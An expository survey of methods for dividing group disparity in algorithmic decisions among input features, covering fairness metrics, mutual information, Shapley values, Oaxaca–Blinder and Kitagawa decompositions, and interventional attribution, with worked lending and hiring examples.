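# Attributing algorithmic disparity to individual features: Shapley, information-theoretic and causal decompositions

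## Group disparity, mutual information and the Shapley value

Feature attribution of group disparity takes a measured difference in how a decision system treats groups of people and divides it among the system's inputs. Auditors, regulators and developers attempt this for lending, hiring, welfare checks and pretrial detention, usually after someone has noticed the difference and wants to know where it comes from.

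Mortgage lending in the United States is a typical case. Most large lenders run applications through automated underwriting software, which weighs credit, income, assets and collateral and returns a recommendation, but staff can still exercise discretion over the final decision. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) tabulates nearly three million home-purchase applications from 2024. Lenders denied 27.2% of those from Black applicants, 21.0% from Hispanic applicants, 12.1% from White applicants and 10.1% from Asian applicants. The approval rates were therefore 72.8% for Black applicants and 87.9% for White applicants, a gap of about 15 percentage points.

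The applicants also differed in income and loan type. Median income was $85,000 among Black applicants and $105,000 among White applicants, and Black applicants were more than twice as likely to seek a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Splitting the gap by feature means finding how many of the 15 points are due to income, how many to loan type, and how many to something else. García and Garriga give an upper limit on the share of the gap that all the recorded characteristics explain together, but it is 41% in their abstract and 30% in their introduction. The public records also leave out credit scores, so even the total to be divided among the features is uncertain.

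Z is the protected attribute, such as race or sex; X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) are the features; Ŷ is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 the favourable one; and Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower would repay. Group disparity means any measured dependence of Ŷ on Z.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Removing race from a lending model's inputs does not ensure that the model treats races alike, because other features can usually predict race well. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. A feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about the protected attribute Z is a proxy. Postcode is the standard example. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, a model that uses postcodes can treat the races differently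 without using race as an input.

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency used a very simple algorithm to decide which recipients of the grant for students living away from home should have their address checked. It scored students on their type of education, their age, and the distance between their postcode and their parents'. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters without using any data on their origin. In one cluster, the algorithm had marked 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% of them had a non-European migration background. In the cluster with the smallest share marked high risk, the figures were 3% and 10%. The government apologized in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

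Removing migration background could not have fixed that system, because it was never an input. It is also not obvious which of the three inputs was responsible for the disparity. Vocational education and living near one's parents both raised the score, and both were more common among students with a non-European background. Younger students also got higher scores, but students over 22 more often had that background, so the age rule alone probably narrowed the disparity. But among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents, students with a non-European background were strongly overrepresented, so being young and living near one's parents were together a proxy for that background, though being young alone was not.

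Newer systems show the same weakness. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight language models 8,373 real mortgage applications, each in two versions that differed only in two fields describing the neighbourhood. Neither version stated the applicant's race. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that reacted most, denied 54.7% of the New York applications set in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the matched versions set in White ones. Another model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. Adding instructions against bias did not reliably help. The test somewhat favours finding a proxy effect, because one of the two fields was the neighbourhood's minority population percentage, which indicates race much more directly than a postcode does. The study also tested the models on their own, not as part of a lender's working system.

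Deleting the proxies too would leave no clear place to stop. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is hard to find legitimate features that do not correlate at least partly with race. Most proxies also have legitimate predictive value, so anyone removing one would first want to know how much of the disparity it accounts for. Regulators have begun to name single features. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest, the state alleged that scoring applicants by the average loan default rate at their college made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to lose points than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations and settled for $2.5 million; DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) dates the settlement to July 2025.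 The assurance gives no figure for how much of any gap in approvals that variable produced.

### Measures of group disparity

Before dividing a disparity one has to measure it, and the common measures can disagree about the same lender. Suppose a lender decides on 100 applicants from group A (Z = 0) and 100 from group B (Z = 1), with these results:

| Applicants | Group A: approved / total | Group B: approved / total | Difference |
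|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 / 100 (60%) | 40 / 100 (40%) | 20 points |
| High income | 48 / 60 (80%) | 16 / 20 (80%) | 0 |
| Low income | 12 / 40 (30%) | 24 / 80 (30%) | 0 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 56 / 80 (70%) | 35 / 50 (70%) | 0 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 4 / 20 (20%) | 5 / 50 (10%) | 10 points |

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference in the first row:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

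Demographic parity holds when this gap is zero, and here the gap is 20 points. The criterion goes back at least to work by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy in 2009.

**Conditional demographic parity** compares only applicants who are alike on some feature L that the auditor accepts as legitimate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, Z = 1) for every value l

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) traces the condition to papers by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders from 2011 and 2013. With income as L, the lender satisfies it exactly, because 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners get a loan in either group. The whole 20-point gap comes from group B having fewer high earners, so whether the gap is fair depends on whether it was fair to condition on income. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that the measure gives a decision maker a way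 to game the system. A decision maker could make almost any gap disappear by putting enough proxies into L.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that bring in the true outcome. **Equal opportunity** asks for equal approval rates among people who deserve approval:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 1)

**Equalized odds** requires equal opportunity and also equal approval rates among those with Y = 0. The lender satisfies equal opportunity, at 70% for both groups, but violates equalized odds because it approves 20% of group A's future defaulters and only 10% of group B's. A well-known dispute over equalized odds concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on more than 100 factors, not including race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recount that in Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as White defendants who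 did not reoffend to have been labelled risky.

The argument for using Y is that even a perfect predictor can violate demographic parity. In the table, 80 people in group A would repay and 50 in group B. A lender that approved exactly those people would have a gap of 30 points, worse than the 20 it has now. A lender can also satisfy parity by approving the qualified applicants in one group and an equal share of unqualified ones in the other. Hardt and colleagues make both of these good objections. But Y is often missing. A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The Dutch auditors had confirmed outcomes for only 3,179 of 298,882 students, so they compared how often each group got a high-risk label instead. For the same reason, most work on attribution divides the unconditional dependence between Z and Ŷ and adds conditioning afterwards.

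### Measuring disparity in bits

A second way to measure that dependence comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The entropy of Z is the uncertainty about a person's group before anyone sees the decision, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z), summing over the groups z

Two groups of equal size have an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Conditional entropy, H(Z|Ŷ), is the average uncertainty that remains once the decision is known. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

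I(Z;Ŷ) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ)

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) takes the disparity to be explained as I(Z;Ŷ), the mutual information between the protected attribute Z and the model's prediction Ŷ. It is zero exactly when Z and Ŷ are independent, which is the condition for demographic parity.

For the lender in the table the sum is short. H(Z) is 1 bit. Half of all applicants are approved, and of those 60% belong to group A; of the rejected, 60% belong to group B. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

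−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits

so I(Z;Ŷ) ≈ 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits. Seeing the decision removes about 3% of the uncertainty about the group.

The mutual information is small for a 20-point gap because, when the rates are nearly equal, it grows with roughly the square of the gap. Halving the gap, to approval rates of 55% and 45%, removes about three quarters of the information and leaves about 0.007 bits. A feature's share of the mutual information is therefore not the same as its share of the percentage-point gap.

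Conditional mutual information does the same job among people who are alike on a third variable:

I(Z;Ŷ|L) = H(Z|L) − H(Z|Ŷ,L)

The conditional mutual information I(Z;Ŷ|L) is the average, over the values of L, of the information the decision gives about the group within each value. Of the measures in the previous section, conditional demographic parity holds when I(Z;Ŷ|L) = 0, and equalized odds holds when I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = 0. In the table, I(Z;Ŷ|L) is zero with income as L, and I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is about 0.004 bits, all of it from the future defaulters. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, note that most fairness definitions quantify one of two independence statements, with or without conditioning on the true outcome, and that mutual information is one of several ways to do so.

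Mutual information can summarise disparity across more than two groups, whereas a difference in rates is easier to read but compares only two. The mortgage figures have four groups, which give six pairwise gaps but a single I(Z;Ŷ) of about 0.015 bits. Mutual information can also detect disparity that appears only when attributes are combined. Suppose a lender approves all the women of one ethnic group, all the men of another and nobody else, with the four combinations equally common. Women and men have the same approval rate, and so do the two ethnic groups, but I(Z;Ŷ) is a full bit when Z is the pair of attributes. Bénesse and colleagues use a toy case of this kind to show that fairness on each attribute separately does not guarantee fairness on the combination. The example also shows that conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it, since sex carries no information about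 the decision on its own but carries one bit once ethnicity is known.

The other reason is that decisions can have more than two outcomes. The Dutch agency sorted students into six risk categories. A lender might approve half of each group, send the rest of group A to a human reviewer and reject the rest of group B. The approval gap would be zero, but the three-way decision would give half a bit of information about group membership.

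Mutual information does not, however, show which group is worse off. It is never negative, and I(Z;Ŷ) is still 0.029 bits if the groups are swapped so that B gets 60% and A gets 40%. It also depends on the groups' relative sizes. Denial rates of 27.2% for Black applicants and 12.1% for White applicants would give about 0.027 bits if the two groups were equally large, but give about 0.014 at their actual ratio of roughly one to six. Mutual information can therefore be very low even when a small minority faces a large gap, which is a good reason to report the rates as well.

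### The Shapley value

Whatever the unit, the total still has to be shared out. The usual tool comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players who earn something together should split it. Here the features are the players. A value function v assigns a number to every subset S of the features, the disparity that this subset produces or accounts for, with v = 0 for the empty set. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

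φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the features in S. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before it. So one lets the features arrive one at a time, in every possible order, notes how much v changes when i arrives, and averages.

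Shapley showed that only one rule meets a short list of conditions, which textbooks now usually state as four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v of the full set, so the whole disparity gets assigned.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

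Suppose the lender's 20-point gap comes from two features, income and postcode. With income alone the gap would be 12 points, and with postcode alone it would be 10. If income comes first, it adds 12 points and postcode adds 8. If postcode comes first, each adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives (12 + 10)/2 = 11 points for income and (8 + 10)/2 = 9 for postcode, which sum to 20 as efficiency requires.

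Each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so the computation grows quickly; 20 features have over a million subsets. Shares can also be negative. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) interpret a negative share of a gap as a sign that the feature offsets the disparity, as the age rule may have done in the Dutch case.

The four conditions determine the division once v is given, but they don't determine v, so they don't prove that the resulting scores are the right ones. The example gave no basis for the values 12 and 10. The lender's model always takes both features as input, so a gap of "12 points with income alone" still needs a definition.

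Suppose the lender's data has two identical postcode columns, and the model uses only the first. One value function gives the model the real values of the features in S, holds the other features constant, and records the resulting gap. The first column gets all 20 points, and the second gets zero because it is a null player. Another value function does not run the model, but records how much of the gap one could predict from the features in S. Either column alone predicts the whole gap, so by symmetry each gets 10 points. Both attributions satisfy all four conditions, but the first describes what the model does, while the second describes where the data contains information about the group.

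The choice of unit affects whether features appear to overlap. In percentage points, income and postcode overlap, since their separate gaps of 12 and 10 add up to more than their joint gap of 20. With the average approval rate kept at 50%, the same three gaps are about 0.010, 0.007 and 0.029 bits, so the two features together now seem to contribute more than the sum of their separate contributions.

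Researchers have proposed five main ways of settling what a feature's contribution is:

- In a linear model, one can multiply the difference between the groups' averages on a feature by the weight the model gives it.
- Interventional attribution changes or freezes a feature at the model's input and credits it with what happens to the disparity.
- Distributional attribution needs only records of groups, features and decisions, and credits a feature with the group information it shares with the decision, which partial information decomposition tries to separate from what each holds alone.
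- A fourth approach declares some features critical to the task, such as a coding test for a programmer, and measures the disparity those features cannot account for.
- Causal approaches set out which variables influence which, in a structural causal model, and assign the disparity to the paths that lead from the group to the decision.

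## Explaining the gap by group averages in linear models

The oldest way to divide a gap between groups is to compare the groups' averages. Demographers and economists devised it to study death rates and wages, and their question differs slightly from an auditor's. If men earn more than women on average, how much of the gap comes from differences in characteristics, such as occupation and experience, and how much from employers paying men and women differently for the same characteristics?

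Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for decomposing the difference between two rates in 1955. Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a version for regression models in 1973, and neither cited Kitagawa. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is the special case of the regression version in which the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is a category, and the regression is fitted by ordinary least squares. Approval rates by income band meet those conditions, so they are a good place to start.

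### Kitagawa's decomposition

The lender in the previous section approved 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups. Suppose instead that it approves only 50% of group B's high earners:

| | Group A: share of applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: share of applicants | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 60% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Low income | 40% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
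| All | 100% | 60% | 100% | 34% |

The gap is now 26 points. The groups differ in their mix of incomes, and the lender also approves high earners at different rates in the two groups. To separate the two effects, we can apply group A's approval rates to group B's applicants. The lender would then approve 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of them. So 20 points of the gap (60 − 40) come from the mix of incomes and 6 points (40 − 34) from the different approval rates.

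One could equally apply group B's rates to group A's applicants. The lender would then approve 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42% of them, so the mix accounts for 8 points of the gap (42 − 34) and the rates for 18 (60 − 42). Both calculations are correct, but income explains 77% of the gap in the first and 31% in the second.

The 12 points that the two answers assign differently come from the differences in mix and rates acting together. Group A has 40 points more high earners, and the lender approves them 30 points more often than the other group's high earners; 0.4 × 0.3 is 0.12. Kitagawa's two-component method averages the two groups' rates and mixes, which splits these 12 points equally and attributes 14 points of the gap to the mix and 12 to the rates. The three-component version attributes 8 points to the mix, 6 to the rates and 12 to their interaction.

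### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

With many characteristics, or continuous ones, there are soon too few people in each cell of such a table. Blinder and Oaxaca fitted a linear regression to each group instead. Let αᴬ be the intercept for group A, βᵢᴬ the coefficient on feature i, and μᵢᴬ the group's average on that feature. A least-squares fit passes through the averages, so

mean outcome in A = αᴬ + Σ βᵢᴬ μᵢᴬ

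and likewise for B. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Σ βᵢᴬ μᵢᴮ, which combines group B's averages with group A's coefficients. The terms rearrange into

gap = Σ βᵢᴬ (μᵢᴬ − μᵢᴮ) + [ (αᴬ − αᴮ) + Σ (βᵢᴬ − βᵢᴮ) μᵢᴮ ]

Economists call the first sum the explained part, or composition effect, and the bracket the unexplained part, or structure effect. This version takes group A as the reference. Adding and subtracting Σ βᵢᴮ μᵢᴬ instead makes group B the reference:

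gap = Σ βᵢᴮ (μᵢᴬ − μᵢᴮ) + [ (αᴬ − αᴮ) + Σ (βᵢᴬ − βᵢᴮ) μᵢᴬ ]

*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) gives a general formula in which the reference coefficient can be any weighted average of the two groups' coefficients. Kitagawa's averaging uses equal weights.

The explained part is already a sum over features, which is what an auditor wants. The unexplained part can also be split by feature, but the shares depend on where each feature's scale starts. For example, counting years of schooling from age 16 instead of from birth shifts some of the unexplained gap between schooling and the intercept, even though the schooling itself is the same. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which uses the method to study how exposed jobs are to AI, gives detailed contributions only for the explained part.

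The choice of reference can change the sign of the explained part of a gap. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate on admission, mortality was 3.5 points higher for men. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' measurements on admission accounted for 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference, they accounted for −0.7, which would mean that men arrived in slightly better condition. The sign changed because several measurements had positive coefficients among women and negative ones among men.

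That single case is weak evidence, since neither the −0.7 nor the 3.5-point gap itself differed significantly from zero. But Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables. Reversals significant at the 5% level were rare with linear regression (2 subsets) and considerably more common with TabPFN, the more flexible model (19 subsets).

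Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both references. They object to averaging them because the average of a positive and a negative number hides the disagreement. In the heart-rate case, it would be 0.7 points, close to zero. Their advice seems right, and the second calculation takes almost no extra work.

### Whether "unexplained" means discriminatory

Oaxaca's 1973 paper interpreted the difference in coefficients between men and women as the effect of discrimination. The usual objection is that the unexplained part also contains the effects of factors missing from the data, such as credit scores in the public mortgage records. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, explicitly includes unobserved factors, defining the unexplained part as the difference in associations plus the contribution of those factors.

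One response is to observe more about each person. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024) uses large pretrained models to compare men and women with the same detailed labour-market history. But the comparison needs people from both groups at every history, and such matches become harder to find as the histories become more detailed. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) offers an estimator for groups that overlap only partly.

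One can also ask how strong the missing factors would have to be to explain the rest of the gap. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025) had data only on age, preferred occupation and preferred region, and a very large share of the gap stayed unexplained. Unobserved factors with about a third of occupation's contribution would account for all of the unexplained part. The paper considers a third a lot because occupation is a powerful predictor. But the missing factors it lists include skills and work experience, which could plausibly contribute that much together.

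The explained part of a gap can still result from discrimination. If employers kept women out of better-paid occupations, occupation would explain part of the wage gap, but discrimination would have caused that part. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* uses the split mainly to decide whether to investigate bargaining and wage setting, if the gap is unexplained, or career paths, if differences in work history account for it. In lending, a feature can explain a gap without legally justifying it. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a US online lending platform, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business reason sufficient to justify disparities.

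The explained part also does not predict what would happen if someone equalised the features. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) sets out the extra conditions under which one can interpret it as such a prediction.

### One linear score for everyone

A lender that scores every applicant with the same linear formula has one intercept and one set of coefficients, so the unexplained part is zero and both references give the same answer. Writing the score as f(X) = β₀ + Σ βᵢXᵢ, the gap in average scores is

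E[f(X) | Z = 0] − E[f(X) | Z = 1] = Σ βᵢ (μᵢᴬ − μᵢᴮ)

Each feature contributes its coefficient times the difference in its group averages. The formula is exact, even when the features are correlated, and it uses only the coefficients and the averages.

Suppose the score is 2·income + 1·tenure, where tenure is time in the current job and both features are in standardised units. Group A averages 1.0 on income and 0.2 on tenure; group B averages 0.4 and 0.5. The average scores are 2.2 and 1.3, a gap of 0.9, which divides as follows:

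- Income: 2 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 1.2
- Tenure: 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.3

Tenure's contribution is negative because longer tenure raises the score and group B has longer tenure on average. It offsets a quarter of the gap that income produces. If the lender dropped tenure and kept income's coefficient at 2, the gap would grow from 0.9 to 1.2. If it retrained the model without tenure, income's coefficient would probably change, by an amount the formula does not give. These contributions are easier to read in score units than as percentages of the gap, which would be 133% and −33%.

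Each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are switched from one group's values to the other's, so a Shapley calculation that does this would also give 1.2 and −0.3. The whole gap is "explained" in the economists' sense, and would be even if one of the features were postcode. For a single score, the split between explained and unexplained therefore gives no information about discrimination, and the useful part is the list of contributions.

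### Machine-learning models

An auditor who cannot see a model's formula might regress its decisions on the features, separately for each group, and apply Oaxaca–Blinder to the results. If the model is non-linear, this can produce an unexplained part even when the formula is the same for both groups. For example, a lender might score everyone by the square of their income. If incomes average 2 in group A and 1 in group B, with the same symmetric spread around each average, the gap in average scores is 3. The best-fitting line has a slope of 4 in group A and 2 in group B, because the curve is steeper at higher incomes. With A as the reference, income explains 4 and −1 is unexplained; with B as the reference, income explains 2 and +1 is unexplained. An auditor who equated "unexplained" with discrimination would find discrimination against group A in the first case and against group B in the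 second.

An auditor who can run the model avoids this problem. Koh's method replaces the two regressions with any two prediction functions, and when the functions are identical, the structure effect is zero. It then divides the composition effect among the features using a method related to the Shapley value (see the next section). Functional ANOVA, another way to decompose a non-linear model, splits it into a piece for each feature and each combination of features. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) show in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* that functional ANOVA can attribute these differences to the wrong source. They also prove that a decomposition avoids this error if it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed.

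Auditors can also apply the economists' idea to a model's accuracy. *Credit Scores* (2024) gave marginalised groups of borrowers the same mix of default histories, credit histories and mortgages as other borrowers, and recalculated how well two models ranked them by risk. The original mix was a significant reason why the conventional credit score performed worse on those groups, but this was not the case for the paper's own machine-learning model. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Singh, Xia and colleagues) similarly divides a performance gap between settings into changes in the features and changes in how outcomes depend on them.

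### What averages miss

Two groups can have the same average score and still be approved at different rates. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. A lender that approves scores above 1 approves 16% of the first group and 31% of the second. With the cutoff at −1, it approves 84% and 69%. Because the average scores are equal, the formula for averages has no gap to divide among the features at either cutoff.

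Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, include the spread of scores by measuring disparity with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far scores must move to turn one distribution into another. Their total disparity, U, is the average squared distance from each group's score distribution to a common middle distribution, weighted by group size. If the features are normally distributed within each group, the squared distance between two groups' scores is the squared difference in their means plus the squared difference in their standard deviations, so U is the variance of the group means plus the variance of the group standard deviations.

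Their score may also use the protected attribute directly, with coefficient γ, so that f = β₀ + Σ βᵢXᵢ + γZ. Let μᵢ(Z) be the average of feature i in group Z, and V(Z) the variance of the score within that group. Then

U(f) = γ² Var(Z) + Var(Σ βᵢμᵢ(Z)) + 2γ Cov(Z, Σ βᵢμᵢ(Z)) + Var(√V(Z))

The four terms are, in order:

- Direct mean: the effect of using Z itself.
- Indirect mean: the effect of different feature averages.
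- Interaction: the extent to which those two effects reinforce or offset each other.
- Indirect structural: the effect of different spreads.

A model that leaves out Z has γ = 0, and only the indirect mean and structural terms remain.

To divide the total by feature, Tierny and colleagues assume that features are uncorrelated within each group and approximate the square root by a straight line. Leaving aside the direct term, feature i then contributes

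Uᵢ ≈ βᵢ² Var(μᵢ(Z)) + βᵢ⁴ Var(σᵢ²(Z)) / 4V̄ + 2γβᵢ Cov(Z, μᵢ(Z))

where σᵢ²(Z) is the variance of the feature in group Z and V̄ is the average of V(Z). These contributions do not add up exactly even then, because the sum omits two cross-terms for every pair of features i and j:

2βᵢβⱼ Cov(μᵢ(Z), μⱼ(Z)) + 2βᵢ²βⱼ² Cov(σᵢ²(Z), σⱼ²(Z)) / 4V̄

The paper argues that the approximation can be highly accurate when the features' own contributions are much larger than the cross-terms. With two groups, however, the first cross-term is non-zero whenever the score uses two features whose averages both differ, and it can be large. In the income and tenure example, with groups of equal size and equal spread, the true total is (0.9/2)² = 0.2025. The additive formula gives 0.36 for income and 0.0225 for tenure. Their sum, 0.3825, is nearly twice the true total because the formula omits the cross-term of −0.18.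 Squaring also removes the sign, so tenure appears to add to the disparity when it actually reduces it. Giving each feature half of the cross-term corrects both problems. Income then gets 0.27 and tenure −0.0675, in the same proportion as 1.2 and −0.3.

Correlation between features within groups adds more cross-terms, because V(Z) then includes 2βᵢβⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | Z) for every pair. If that covariance differs between groups, the spread of the scores can differ too, even when each feature has the same distribution in both groups. For example, if a score is the sum of two features that each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, the score has a variance of 3 in the first group and 1 in the second. Neither feature alone explains this difference, which Tierny and colleagues call covariance disparity.

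In their experiments on 20,000 simulated people with five features, increasing each source of disparity mainly increased the matching terms. That was to be expected, since the simulated features were normally distributed, as the formula assumes. They also tested a correction, which standardises scores within each group and then gives every group the same mean and spread. On three real datasets they report only a total, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest demographic parity gap that any single cutoff on the score could produce:

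| Dataset and prediction | Linear model using Z | Same model without Z | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US communities: violent crime | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Law students: grades | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Intensive care patients: blood pressure | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Deleting the protected attribute removed most of the disparity for law students but very little in the other two cases, where nearly all the disparity came through the other features. The correction noticeably reduced accuracy only on the crime data, where the average share of variance explained within groups fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

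An earlier method by Fukuchi and Sakuma, which allows for different averages but assumes equal spreads, left disparities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.13. This suggests that spread matters in real data too, though the earlier method was erratic on the intensive care data and the four terms were not measured separately there. Scoring someone with the correction also requires knowing their group, and *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* notes that putting race or gender into a risk model would violate US fair lending law. A lender could use the four-part formula to diagnose a disparity, but probably could not use the accompanying correction.

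## Crediting a feature with the change it makes in the model

An auditor who can run a lender's model can use interventional attribution, which credits a feature with the change in the gap between groups when its input changes. The credits describe the model the lender uses, however non-linear it is, and an input that the model ignores gets zero credit. The same procedure works for approval rates, error rates or any other measure computed from the model's outputs. If the auditor averages the changes using the Shapley value, the credits also add up to the observed gap, so a developer cannot shrink the total by shifting credit between features.

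### Quantitative Input Influence

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) explains the idea with a moving company. Its hiring model receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The model hires 20% of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random one, the model still hires 20% of them. When the analyst instead gives each woman the lifting ability of a randomly chosen applicant, the model hires more women. So the model uses lifting ability and not gender, although both correlate with its decisions.

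The influence of feature i on any quantity Q is the change that such a replacement produces:

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X with Xᵢ replaced by a random draw)

For group disparity, Q is the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates. The random draw comes from the whole population, so it is independent of the person's group and other features.

Datta and colleagues compared influence with measures of association by training models with and without gender as an input. One dataset was Adult, which contains US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. With logistic regression, removing gender barely changed the mutual information between gender and the prediction, which fell from 0.045 to 0.043, while the influence of gender on the predictions fell from 0.036 to zero. On survey data about young people's arrests, the mutual information rose slightly, from 0.049 to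 0.050, while the influence fell from 0.135 to zero. Mutual information alone therefore could not show whether a model was using gender.

They also measured each feature's effect on the gap. On the Adult data, randomising marital status cut the gap between men and women by 9 points and randomising sex cut it by 7, so the largest source of the disparity was a proxy for sex. Randomising "relationship", a field with values such as husband and wife, raised the gap by 9 points. In the arrests model, drug history was correlated with race, but randomising it raised the gap between racial groups by 8 points, so the model's use of it had made the gap smaller.

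Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature's influence. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either feature alone makes no difference. In the Adult data, no single feature had any influence on the prediction for more than half of the 19,537 people that Datta and colleagues examined. They therefore also randomised sets of features together, and used the Shapley value to average what each feature adds to a set. But they applied that average to decisions about individuals, and still changed one feature at a time when measuring group disparity.

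### Shapley shares of the gap

Two papers from 2020 use the Shapley value to divide the gap itself. Lundberg, in *Explaining Quantitative Measures of Fairness*, starts from SHAP, a popular software tool that splits each person's score among the model's inputs. A feature's share of the gap is the difference between its average part in the women's scores and its average part in the men's. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, define a value function for the gap and apply the Shapley value to that function. The two methods give the same shares if they use the same model output and the same replacement values, because the Shapley value is linear.

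The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a measure of disparity, such as the demographic parity gap.
2. For every subset S of the features, give the model each person's real values for the features in S and take the rest from another person, drawn at random from the whole dataset. The gap that results is v(S).
3. Divide the full gap among the features with the Shapley value, which averages the changes in v that each one makes.

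If f is the model's output and X′ is the randomly drawn person, the value function for demographic parity is

v(S) = E[f(X_S, X′_rest) | Z = 0] − E[f(X_S, X′_rest) | Z = 1]

When S is empty, both groups get inputs from the same pool, so the gap is zero. When S contains every feature, everyone has their own values and v is the observed gap, so the credits sum to that gap. For a single linear score, each feature's credit is its coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature.

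Suppose an employer approves applicants who pass two tests. The applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, and the test results are independent within each group. Applicants in group A pass the first test with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. In group B, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. A random applicant therefore passes the first test with probability 0.65 and the second with probability 0.5.

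| Real results used | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| First test only | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Second test only | 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 | 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Both tests | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.28 |

The first test raises the gap by 0.15 whether it joins the model before the second test (from 0 to 0.15) or after it (from 0.13 to 0.28). The second test adds 0.13 in either order. So the first test accounts for 0.15 of the 0.28 gap and the second for 0.13.

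Other fairness measures need only a different average, and Begley and colleagues give versions for equalized odds and conditional demographic parity. They let f be the predicted probability, so their credits sum to the gap in average probabilities. A lender with a cutoff would need to use its yes-or-no decisions as f to explain the gap in its decisions. A 2024 version by Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues depends on the threshold for turning scores into decisions. According to Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, it can divide a gap such as the difference in true positive rates between men and women into Shapley shares for each feature.

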